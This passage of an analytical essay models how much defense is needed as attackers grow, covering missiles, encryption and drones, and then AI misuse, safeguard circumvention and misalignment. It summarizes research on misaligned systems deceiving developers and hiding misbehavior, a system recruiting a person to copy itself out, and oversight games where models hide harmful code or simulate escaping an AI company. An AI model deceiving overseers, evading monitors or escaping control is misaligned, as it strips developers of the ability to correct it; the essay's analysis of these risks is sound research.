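With $m = 1$, this is the Tullock function, and a defender must invest nine times as much as the attacker to meet a tolerance of 10 percent. With $m = 0.5$ the defender must invest 81 times as much, and with $m = 3$ only about twice as much. Tightening the tolerance to 1 percent at $m = 1$ raises the requirement to 99 times the attacker's investment. But for any fixed $m$ and tolerance, doubling the attacker's investment doubles the required defense.

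The ratio form has good theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review derivations of contest functions and sort them into four types, based on random noise, axioms, someone's optimal choice, or a detailed account of the contest itself. The family of functions that includes the ratio form can be derived in all four ways. This support makes the ratio form a sensible default, but doesn't prove that any particular contest, such as hacking a bank, works this way.

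In the difference form, the outcome depends on how far ahead one side is:

$$F(A, D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(D - A)}}$$

Here $k$ plays the part of $m$. The required defense is the attacker's investment plus a constant:

$$D^* = A + \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{S^*} - 1\right)$$

Hirshleifer's graphs use values of $k$ up to 0.04. At that value, a tolerance of 10 percent requires a lead of about 55. A defender facing an attacker of 100 needs 155, and one facing an attacker of 10,000 needs 10,055. As a share of the attacker's investment, the required lead shrinks from 55 percent to about half a percent. (The table above uses $k = 1$, which makes the lead 2.2.)

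Hirshleifer gave two reasons to take the difference form seriously. First, under the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything, however little its rival invests, but a country that surrenders usually keeps something because the victor has to find and carry off the spoils. Second, in war one more battalion should help most when the two sides are about equal, which is true of the difference form but not of the ratio form. He noted that T. N. Dupuy's study of Second World War battles generally put the point of greatest gain close to equal forces, with a small shift that Dupuy attributed to the German army's greater effectiveness. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit idealized battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or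 distracted.

None of this evidence tests whether the required lead stays constant as both armies grow. Dupuy's battles bear on where the curve is steepest, which is a separate question. Under both forms, a lead of 1,000 soldiers can matter a great deal when an army of 2,000 meets one of 1,000. The difference form implies that the same lead would matter just as much when 101,000 meet 100,000, which is hard to believe.

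The difference form also fits poorly when an attacker who invests nothing should have no chance of success. With $k = 0.04$, an attacker that invests zero against a defense of 55 still has a 10 percent chance. This is reasonable if "success" means a share of a country's wealth after one side gives up, but not if it means breaking into a computer system, which a hacker can't do without trying.

In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun trace the choice between ratio and difference to how chance affects each side's effort. Most analysis assumes that chance multiplies effort, which makes the ratio matter. Hirshleifer's form corresponds to chance that adds to effort or subtracts from it, which makes the difference matter. Ewerhart and Sun think additive chance may be just as plausible, depending on the application. For example, a storm that reduces an army's strength by 10 percent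 is multiplicative, while one that destroys a single bridge regardless of the army's size is additive.

The units of measurement can turn one form into the other. The ratio form depends on the difference between the *logarithms* of the two investments, so a defender that needs nine times the attacker's investment always needs to be about 3.2 doublings ahead. The required defense grows in proportion to the attacker if AI capability is measured by the computing power that went into a system, but stays a constant distance ahead if capability is measured by how many times that power has doubled. A claim about a "constant lead" therefore means little without a stated scale.

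Defense costs can also rise in proportion to the number of places to protect. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (US Congressional Budget Office, 2026) examines how to defend military bases from small drones. Its fullest option for a base five miles square, with 4 radars, 12 systems that detect and jam radio signals, 4 interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers, costs about $74 million to install and $5 million a year to support. Because each base is defended independently, installation at 100 bases costs 100 times as much, or $7.4 billion. At the same cost per base, equipping all 824 installations in the federal database would cost about $61 billion.

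That straight line describes the number of bases, not the size of an attack on one of them. CBO warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete option. Sending more drones at the same base therefore increases the defense it needs, which the $74 million figure doesn't reflect.

### Encryption keys

Encryption is the clearest case in which the defender can spend much less than the attacker and stay safe. An encryption key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try possible keys one by one, which is called a brute-force search. A key of $D$ bits has $2^D$ possible values, so an attacker who tries $A$ of them succeeds with probability $A/2^D$. The required key length is

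$$D^* = \log_2\left(\frac{A}{S^*}\right)$$

Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so the defender can answer every doubling of the attacker's effort with one more bit.

An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a year gets through about $2^{65}$ of them. Against a 128-bit key, the chance of success is about one in ten billion billion. If the attacker becomes a million times faster, the defender needs 20 more bits to keep the same odds. The extra bits require little additional computation. In AES, the most widely used cipher, going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14 and multiplies the number of possible keys by $2^{128}$.

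The formula assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess. A mathematical weakness in the cipher would break that assumption, and so would a large quantum computer. Against ciphers like AES, the best known quantum method would need roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. Doubling the key length would restore the old level of safety, and the required length would still grow slowly as the attacker grows. A quantum computer would do far worse damage to the public-key systems that browsers have long used to agree on a secret key, because longer keys would add only modestly to its work. Those systems need different mathematics, and the US standards agency NIST published the first replacement algorithms in 2024.

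Attackers can also bypass encryption by stealing the key from the computer that stores it, exploiting a flaw in the program that uses it, or tricking the person who knows the password. Each route has its own curve for how much defense is needed as the attacker grows. An attacker who can choose will take the easiest route, so the defender has to protect them all, and cheap protection on one does little to lower the total cost. Against larger attackers, the routes with the steepest curves come to account for most of the defender's spending.

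### Missile defense and the price of the next missile

Missile defense is the opposite case. In Washburn and Kress's model, where $P$ is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile and $Q$ the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship, a defender that tolerates $S^*$ expected hits needs

$$D^* = A \cdot \frac{\ln(QA/S^*)}{-\ln(1 - P)}$$

If every surviving missile hits ($Q = 1$), interceptors work half the time ($P = 0.5$), and the defender allows one hit, the formula reduces to $D^* = A \log_2 A$. Two missiles then require one interceptor each, or 2 in all; eight require three each, or 24; and sixty-four require six each, or 384. The defender needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows because the same leak rate would let more missiles through.

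Better interceptors lower the curve without changing its shape. If each one works 90 percent of the time, 100 missiles require 200 interceptors and 1,000 missiles require 3,000. The shape does change with the kind of harm the defender tolerates. A defender willing to let through one missile in 16 needs four of the weaker interceptors per missile at any scale, so the required defense grows in proportion to the attack. A military planner protecting a large airfield from ordinary explosives might accept that. With nuclear warheads, the number that get through matters much more than the share, because each one could destroy a city.

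The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender pays to offset an addition to the attack, divided by what the attacker pays for the addition. In 1985, Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, used a version of it as a test for missile defense. He argued that the United States should deploy defenses only if they could survive an attack and were "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to defeat it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could simply build more missiles.

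Nitze's test depends on the slope of $D^*(A)$, not its height. In the example with interceptors that work half the time, one more missile requires about 4.5 more interceptors if the attacker already has 8 missiles, 7.5 if it has 64, and 11.4 if it has 1,000. To pass, an interceptor would have to cost less than 22 percent as much as a missile in the first case, 13 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third. A defense can therefore pass against a small arsenal and fail against a large one, even if prices stay the same. Under the ratio form with a 10 percent tolerance, a unit of defense must cost less than one ninth as much as a unit of attack at every scale. Where the required defense has reached a ceiling, another unit of attack requires no more defense, so the defense always passes.

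Nitze was responding to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to protect the country from Soviet missiles. One design from that program, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors to find targets without help from other satellites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes Brilliant Pebbles as more or less what the Trump administration is now considering for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield for the United States.

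In May 2026 CBO estimated that a national missile defense system with roughly the capabilities the president had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. Acquisition accounts for just over $1 trillion of that, and about 70 percent of the acquisition cost is for space-based interceptors. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the space-based layer would have 7,800 satellites at $22 million each and need nearly 1,600 replacements a year, because each satellite lasts only five years. The satellites have to fly low to reach a missile within three to five minutes, and at that height the thin air drags them down. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* (2026) reports that this layer could engage only 10 targets at once.

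As a rough estimate, the defense needs 780 satellites per target (7,800 divided by 10), which cost about $17 billion at the initial price, before any replacements. Most satellites in low orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so if an attacker launched 20 missiles together from one region instead of 10, the defense would need roughly twice as many satellites. If each extra missile costs the attacker $200 million, an assumption generous to the defense, a satellite would have to cost no more than about $256,000 to pass Nitze's test, around one eighty-sixth of CBO's figure.

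General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, disputes estimates of this kind. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an older system and multiply it. He may be right that mass production would make the satellites much cheaper, and CBO said it could not estimate the cost of the system the Pentagon has in mind, because the Pentagon has published few details. But prices would have to fall very far to change the answer. Guetlein also told Congress that the space-based interceptors might not make it into the final design, and would not go into production if they were unaffordable, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). That is a looser standard than Nitze's, because a defense can be affordable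 and still cost more than the missiles that would defeat it.

A defense fails Nitze's test if a rival can undo it by spending less than the defender, but it can still be worth buying. A poor country with a handful of missiles might not be able to afford more, even at a low price, and a defender might be willing to pay billions to save one city. By contrast, CBO expects a full-scale attack by a rival of similar strength to overwhelm the system, according to Federal News Network's account of the estimate.

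### Erosion of existing defenses

In every function so far, the attacker's growth leaves the defender's existing investment as useful as it was. Interceptors still hit half the time, and a flaw that the defender has fixed stays fixed. James Bono's model of AI in cybersecurity, in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops this assumption. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, the attacker works on evading detection, and if the defender is good at sorting through alarms, the attacker floods it with alarms. For a single attack surface, the probability of a breach is

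$$q = \frac{q_0\, h(a)}{q_0\, h(a) + (1 - q_0)(1 + \delta(a)\, d\, s)}$$

Here $a$ and $d$ measure how intensively the attacker and the defender use AI, and $q_0$ is the breach probability when neither uses any. The function $h(a)$ starts at 1 and rises as AI makes attacks more potent. The function $\delta(a)$ measures how effective the defender's AI is. It starts at $\delta_0$ and falls as the attacker's AI adapts to the defender's. The quantity $s$ reflects how much useful information the defender's tools can draw on.

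To hold the breach probability at its starting level, $q_0$, the defender has to raise the term in the last bracket as fast as $h(a)$ rises. The required intensity is

$$d = \frac{h(a) - 1}{\delta(a)\, s}$$

The table uses $h(a) = \sqrt{1 + a}$, so attackers get diminishing returns from AI, and sets $\delta_0 s = 1$. In the version with erosion, $\delta(a) = \delta_0/(1 + a)$.

| Attacker's use of AI ($a$) | Potency of attacks ($h$) | Required defense without erosion | Effectiveness left after erosion | Required defense with erosion |
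|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 1/16 | 48 |
| 99 | 10 | 9 | 1/100 | 900 |

Without erosion, the required defense grows more slowly than the attacker, but with erosion it grows faster. At high levels of $a$, a fourfold increase with erosion requires roughly eight times the defense. The attacker's weapons are equally potent in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the erosion of the defender's tools.

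The numbers depend heavily on how fast effectiveness erodes, which Bono's paper doesn't measure because it is theoretical. The form used here is steep, exactly on the boundary of a condition that Bono uses to guarantee that the arms race has at most one interior equilibrium. If effectiveness fell a tenth as fast, as $\delta_0/(1 + 0.1a)$, the last row would require about 98 instead of 900. The intensities are also not dollar amounts, so if AI tools become cheaper, both the defender and the attacker could increase their use many times over on the same budget.

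Defenders can slow erosion by attacking their own systems with AI and fixing what they find. Bono argues that this can't stop erosion entirely, because the attacker adapts immediately while the defender has to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything. His argument is about incentives and procedures, and it would be weaker if defenders got much faster at testing and installing changes.

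Drone defense offers a physical example. CBO's cheapest option to cover a whole base costs about $13 million and relies only on the 12 radio systems, which detect and jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. In the war in Ukraine, both sides now fly some drones along preprogrammed routes and steer others through thin fiber-optic cables. Neither kind depends on a radio link, so jamming has no effect on them. An attacker that switches to such drones removes most of the value of the radio systems without sending more drones. CBO expects defenses to need continual updates and replacement every four or five years, and says the Defense Department already spends over $300 million a year on research and testing in this field. This spending keeps a base about as safe as before while the drones change.

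In Bono's model, a defender that weighs costs against expected losses would fall short of the required amount, letting the breach probability rise with the square root of $h/\delta$. In the example, as $a$ goes from 3 to 99, that probability would rise about 2.2-fold without erosion and about 11-fold with it, provided the losses at stake are large enough for the defender to keep investing throughout.

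$D^*(A)$ takes the attacker's size as given, but the attacker chooses how much to invest. In Bono's simulations, when erosion is mild, a moderate defense makes AI attacks unprofitable, so the attacker gives them up and the defender never faces a large attacker. When erosion is severe, the attacker keeps investing heavily, and both sides settle into an expensive contest. Bono's result for defenders with many attack surfaces depends on how well they share information, and it belongs in the discussion of safeguards on AI models.

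### Whether the balance has changed much in practice

The curves in the table differ enormously, and history might show which are common. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that it shows a surprisingly stable balance between offense and defense. His main evidence is the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013, which swings widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to tanks and bombers. He also observes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet, and that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

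His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend itself. An invading country has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that helped only attackers would not change the distribution of power very much, because each side would need both offense and defense.

If Tabarrok is right about the facts, they fit the ratio form best, because under that form equal growth on both sides leaves the outcome unchanged. But steady harm doesn't show that the required defense is cheap, since harm would also stay steady if the required defense rose steeply and defenders kept up by spending more and more. Telling these cases apart requires data on what defenders spent. Tabarrok gives one such figure, that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. Computing power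 grew far more than that, but defenders' computers improved too, so their investment measured in capability also grew far more than fivefold. People also tend to put valuable things online only once they can mostly protect them, which keeps losses low even when defense is hard.

O'Keefe, who calls himself an outsider to offense-defense theory, responded in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. He agrees that the question bears on whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned system, and he finds the lack of a long-run trend interesting. But he doubts that deaths in war measure the balance. He argues that the balance exists between a particular pair of states, usually over a particular territory, rather than across the whole world. The theory also predicts that deaths could rise either way, since easy conquest should make wars more frequent but strong defense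 can make them longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He suggests looking instead at territory, which has changed a lot. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent.

Territory is an imperfect measure too. Large states have grown through conquest, but also through better administration, transport and farming, and none of these is the same as an advantage for the attacker at equal investment. O'Keefe's stronger point is that a long-run average can't reassure anyone who might lose in the meantime. Stronger neighbors have destroyed or absorbed many societies, and it didn't help those societies that their conquerors' advantage later faded. An attacker that expects its advantage to fade also has a reason to use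 it quickly. The relevant quantity for a defender is therefore the largest shortfall in its defense, even if that shortfall is brief.

O'Keefe also questions whether Tabarrok's explanation would apply to AI. States look for defenses against their own weapons because they expect rivals to copy them. An AI system that no longer needed human labor might not need such defenses. O'Keefe's crude example is a system that makes the air unbreathable, which would force people to spend enormous sums on sealed environments but pose little threat to the system. The system might also keep its methods secret or use weapons that people could not operate. His argument depends on a system far more independent than any that exists today, so it is a reason not to assume the historical pattern will hold for AI, but it is not evidence that the pattern will break.

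The last disagreement is about the deadliest wars. On O'Keefe's reading of the same graph, wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year did not occur between 1400 and 1600, but happened several times a century afterwards. The Thirty Years' War had no equal for about 300 years, until two wars in the twentieth century. If the worst outcomes matter most, a rise in the peaks is more important than a flat average. A commenter on his essay suggested that wars in the 1600s may have been just as destructive for the countries that fought them, but involved a smaller part of the world. The English Civil War killed a larger share of its country's people than the world wars killed of the world's, yet it barely shows in a global total. If so, the peaks have risen because more countries now fight at the same time, not necessarily because attacks have become harder to defend against.

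## Who attacks and who defends when the subject is AI safety

A required-defense curve is useful only if it is clear who the attacker is and what the attacker invests. This is obvious with missiles but less so with AI, because "defending against more capable AI" can refer to three different contests. Criminals or hostile states may use AI against the rest of society, people may try to get dangerous help from a model that its developer has trained to refuse, or a misaligned system may act against its own developers.

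### The three contests

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks of AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI that runs a power grid may burn out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Contest models don't apply to mistakes, and the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering for them, such as testing. It also sets aside structural risks, which arise when many people, organizations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

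Misuse involves two contests between attackers and defenders. Developers can try to keep attackers from getting dangerous help, and everyone else can prepare for attackers who already have it.

| Contest | Attacker's investment ($A$) | Defender's investment ($D$) | Attack success ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI against society | Money, working time and computing power spent on attacks | Money or work spent on fixing software, screening orders for dangerous DNA, stockpiling vaccines and so on | Break-ins, money lost or people harmed |
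| People trying to misuse a guarded model | Hours or queries spent looking for a way past the safeguards | Work spent on testing, repairs, filters and monitoring | The chance of getting dangerous help, or how long a way in stays open |
| A misaligned system acting against its developers | The system's skill, number of copies and access to other systems | Work, computing power or AI capability spent on oversight and control | The chance that it does serious harm before anyone stops it |

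**Attacks on society.** No single organization is responsible for the defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) groups protective measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. The choice of $S$ determines which of these measures count as defense. Offline backups don't prevent break-ins, so they have no value if $S$ is the number of break-ins, but they can be very valuable if $S$ is the money lost.

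$D$ is easiest to measure in money, but it is hard to tell how much protection the money provides. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for safeguarding societal systems, and that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes AI resilience. They also find little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Without that evidence, nobody can calculate how much a given sum would reduce $S$.

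AI raises both $A$ and $D$ in this contest, so an estimate that counts only one increase can mislead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks while assuming that AI gives defenders no help. Its result is therefore an upper bound, and the paper identifies a matching model of defense as necessary work. The overestimate is largest for the less capable attackers and smallest where the estimated harm is greatest.

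**Misuse of a guarded model.** In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker invests effort in searching for a way past the safeguards, and the defender invests in finding and repairing weaknesses. The attacker's success depends on the probability of a compromise and how long it lasts. Developers can estimate the effort an attack takes by paying testers to attempt one. Shah and colleagues warn that a real attacker may try much harder than the testers, so they suggest giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

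In this contest, the model's capability is closer to the prize than to the attacker's investment. The same trick might get a bad poem out of a weak model and instructions for a weapon out of a strong one, so greater capability mainly lowers the attack success rate that a developer can tolerate. Suppose the possible damage grows tenfold and the developer cuts the tolerated success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. Under the ratio form with $m = 1$, the required defense rises elevenfold, even if attackers try no harder. If safeguards worked like encryption keys, 3.3 extra bits would be enough. A more valuable prize should also attract more effort from attackers, which raises the requirement further.

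**Misalignment.** A misaligned system has no budget in the usual sense. Its investment might be the number of copies running, the computing power they use, or the permissions they hold, and its developer normally sets all of these. Its success is also harder to observe than a missile hitting a ship, since a system that deceives its developers well may leave no sign of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than other AI research because safety is harder to measure and systems may try to hide misbehavior. A developer can count the researcher-months it spends on safety without knowing whether they have lowered $S$.

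The contests also affect one another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One possible reason is that a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user. They think alignment methods that avoid the tradeoff are possible in principle, and recommend robustness, control methods and good governance to limit misuse. Shah and colleagues describe a case combining two contests, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Adding up separate required-defense curves would miss both interactions.

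### How technology moves the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three effects of technology, which affect the contest success function differently. Technology can create a new form of conflict, which needs its own function. It can change the terms of an existing conflict, which alters the function, so two armies of a given size would fight a different battle with the weapons of 1850 than with those of 1910. It can also increase investment, which moves both sides along the same function.

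Curves for required defense can predict only the effects of added investment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), the same two researchers explain why other changes are harder to forecast. They borrow political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative changes in military power. The first dreadnought, a new type of battleship, was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more was quantitative. New kinds of weapons call for new tactics, which both sides learn partly by trial and error in combat. Most analysts before the First World War therefore failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored the defense.

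A rise in AI capability can be either kind of change. Running a thousand more copies of an agent that already searches for software flaws is close to pure investment, though it increases $A$ by less than a thousandfold because copies of one model are likely to find many of the same flaws. Running many copies may also have effects that are hard to foresee from one copy. Shah and colleagues suggest that automating existing human skills and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve.

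A new skill changes the function. Take the zero-day model with 10 flaws, 9 of which the defender has found. An attacker can then find at most one zero day, however hard it searches. Now suppose a new AI model can recognize a kind of flaw that no earlier tool or person could, and the program contains 5 of these. An attacker with the new model can find 15 flaws, 6 of which the defender has missed. To hold the attacker to one zero day, the defender may now need to find up to 14 flaws instead of 9.

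One way to tell whether a new model is added investment or a changed function is to ask whether enough copies of an older model could do the same work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that many tasks require some minimum level of ability, and that the average toddler wins no games of chess. A thousand toddlers would do no better. It makes sense to treat the new model's advantage as investment only if spending more on copies of the older model could match it. The answer will differ from task to task, so one new model may be added investment in writing fraudulent emails and a changed function in finding software flaws.

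Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI had mostly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of cyberattack and had not created new ones. That supports treating AI as added investment, at least for cyberattacks up to that date. They also caution that a rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection, or something unrelated.

Making AI capability an input would keep the function itself fixed, but it would not provide data about capability levels that nobody has reached yet, so the curve for those levels would still be a guess. *The Adversarial Discount* partly takes this approach, with separate terms for the potency of attacks and the erosion of defenses. Combining the two terms would make the attacker's return from AI independent of the defender's spending, which would remove the interaction between the two sides.

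### When the same work costs a tenth as much

Capability and investment are easy to confuse because cheaper AI changes capability without necessarily changing investment. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have $10,000 to spend looking for them. The table applies the zero-day model as AI lowers the price of finding a flaw for both sides. The last two columns show what it would take to keep the attacker to 50 expected zero days.

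| Cost of finding one flaw | Flaws each side finds for $10,000 | Expected zero days | Flaws the defender must find to allow only 50 | Cost of finding that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 99 | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,500 | $95,000 |
| $2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 9,900 | $19,800 |
| $1 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,950 | $9,950 |

When the price falls from $100 to $10, the attacker's expected zero days rise ninefold, although neither side spends more. The contest success function changes if inputs are measured in dollars, because the same two budgets now give a different result, but it stays the same if they are measured in flaws found, because both sides have only moved along it. It is therefore a mistake to fit a curve in dollars at one price and use it at another.

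The defender has to find almost twice as many flaws as before, but the required spending falls from $500,000 to under $10,000. The same row of the table can therefore be described as a rise or a fall in safety requirements, depending on whether they are measured in flaws found or in dollars.

The example assumes that both sides pay the new price. If only the attacker did, it would find all 10,000 flaws at $1 each while the defender had found 100, so it would have 9,900 zero days instead of none. The example also leaves out the cost of fixing flaws, which may not fall as quickly as the cost of finding them.

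Budgets may not stay fixed either. An attack that earns $50 isn't worth making if it costs $100, but it is if it costs $10, so lower costs can bring in new attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the extra attacks that AI makes possible as a fraction of the existing number. It acknowledges that this estimate would be too low if the number of attacks depended on what AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are, which might happen if AI ran attacks on its own at machine speed.

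### How others have applied the concept to AI

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) ask whether releasing an AI system makes society as a whole more or less safe, instead of making the usual comparison between a particular attacker and a particular defender. They list six factors that affect the answer and illustrate each one with disinformation.

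| Factor | What it covers | Example from disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | The range of things a system can do, and how well it does them | A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health claims that convince professionals, or spot subtle errors in such claims |
| Access and control | Who can use the system, at what cost, and how finely they can direct it | Cheap, open access lets almost anyone produce false stories in bulk |
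| Adaptability | How easily people can retrain the system or transfer its skills to another one | Attackers can train away a model's filters, and defenders can train it to recognize new tactics |
| Spread and release | How the developer distributes the system, and how easily it fits into other software | A developer can watch for misuse of a model it hosts, but not of one that anyone can download |
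| Safeguards | Technical limits, monitoring and audits | Unusually heavy use can reveal an organized campaign |
| Social and political context | International tensions and the strength of regulation | Rules on labeling AI-generated content can help readers judge what they see |

These factors don't correspond neatly to $A$ and $D$. Access and release determine who can invest, capability determines how much each unit of investment achieves, and safeguards are the defender's investment when someone tries to misuse a guarded model. The list is useful for checking what a contest success function might leave out, but it doesn't show how the balance changes as investment grows. Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future work and suggest simulations and maps of how the factors interact.

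Corsi and colleagues argue that AI technology is broadly neutral, but that attackers often have an advantage in practice because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. They add that this advantage will tend to grow with the number of weak points. The zero-day model partly supports this, since doubling the number of flaws doubles the effort needed to get past the point where the attacker does best. Beyond that point, though, further growth in effort helps the defender, a possibility they don't discuss.

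Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and how to steer the balance toward safety. A tool that finds software flaws can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them, and broad restrictions on such tools could also hold back defenders. Bengio and colleagues say the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, hospitals and power companies need proof that an AI security tool is reliable before they can use it, and there is no standard way to provide that proof, while attackers can use whatever works. On biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

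### Curves for alignment

Nobody appears to have used this literature to fit a curve to data on how much alignment effort a given level of AI capability requires, though several works come close in different ways.

The essay *safety tax functions*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, draws nearly the same curve as $D^*(A)$, plotting the safety investment a technology needs against its capability. The curve levels off when a problem has a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant building materials, and keeps rising for problems like computer security. The essay calls the ratio of safety investment to capability investment the "safety tax" and suggests that its peak probably matters most. A peak of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to meet, while a peak at which safety needs a thousand times as much investment as capability would require very serious coordination. For AI, the essay places the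 expected peak at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. The curves are illustrations and are not based on data.

Economic models of AI development usually assume a relationship between safety effort and risk, then study how companies behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a contest success function to model competition between rival AI developers, while the chance of a disaster depends separately on how safe each developer is. A summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, notes that safety may cost more at higher levels of performance, and that developers' response to cheaper computing power depends critically on how fast this cost rises.

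*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another racing model, shows how much can depend on that kind of assumption. It varies the "safety yield," which determines how much a given safety effort reduces risk. With the yield at three quarters of its baseline, labs in a race devote 95 percent of their capacity to research and face an 89 percent risk. With a higher yield, the risk falls to 66 percent, but the labs also race faster, raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent. Across the higher yields tested, the faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

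*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models oversight as a field of research with its own rate of progress. In one example, developers move a growing share of their labor from capabilities to oversight, enough to prevent runaway growth in capabilities. Oversight still falls behind, because each advance in oversight makes the next one harder. With the example's numbers, oversight eventually grows roughly as the square root of capability, so a hundredfold gain in capability comes with about a tenfold gain in oversight. The paper cautions that using the ratio of the two to judge whether oversight is adequate is an assumption. It recommends measuring the budget for oversight research, how quickly the research responds to added labor, and how quickly it gets harder.

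The closest thing to a fitted curve comes from Engels and colleagues, who had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated each model with Elo scores, as in chess. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores, so this is again the difference form. To keep the opponent's chance of success at 10 percent, the overseer's score has to be about 380 points higher.

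That lead is in skill at the particular game, which can grow faster or slower than general ability. In Mafia, a game of hidden identities, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the general ability an overseer needs rises more slowly than the opponent's. When opponents hid harmful code in a program, they gained more from general ability than overseers did, so the ability an overseer needs rises faster than the opponent's. In debates and in a simulated escape from an AI company, a more capable opponent did little better than a weaker one, so the ability an overseer needs barely rises.

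These results measure defense by the overseer's ability, so they don't show how much money or labor it would take to reach a given score. The games are also much simpler than the real problem. Stronger models did better in the code-hiding game mainly because their code worked more often, not because they hid it better, and playing the part of an escaping AI is different from escaping. Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if trusted models oversaw slightly stronger ones, which then oversaw stronger ones still. With a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games.

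## Software vulnerabilities as a test of the models

Software security provides the closest thing to a real test of the models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, growth on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws. In 2026, AI systems became good enough at finding flaws that several large software makers searched their products far more thoroughly than before. Their results, and what attackers did in the same months, can be used to check the model's assumptions one at a time.

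### What defenders found

In 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent it bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, this first round produced 22 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and 90 other bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

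The monthly totals come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). They rose to between 60 and 70 fixes in February and March and to 423 in April. Press reports on later rounds include TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

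| Round | Tools | Flaws | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Security flaws the model found |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | Security flaws the model found |
| All of April 2026 | Every method | 423 | Security fixes shipped |
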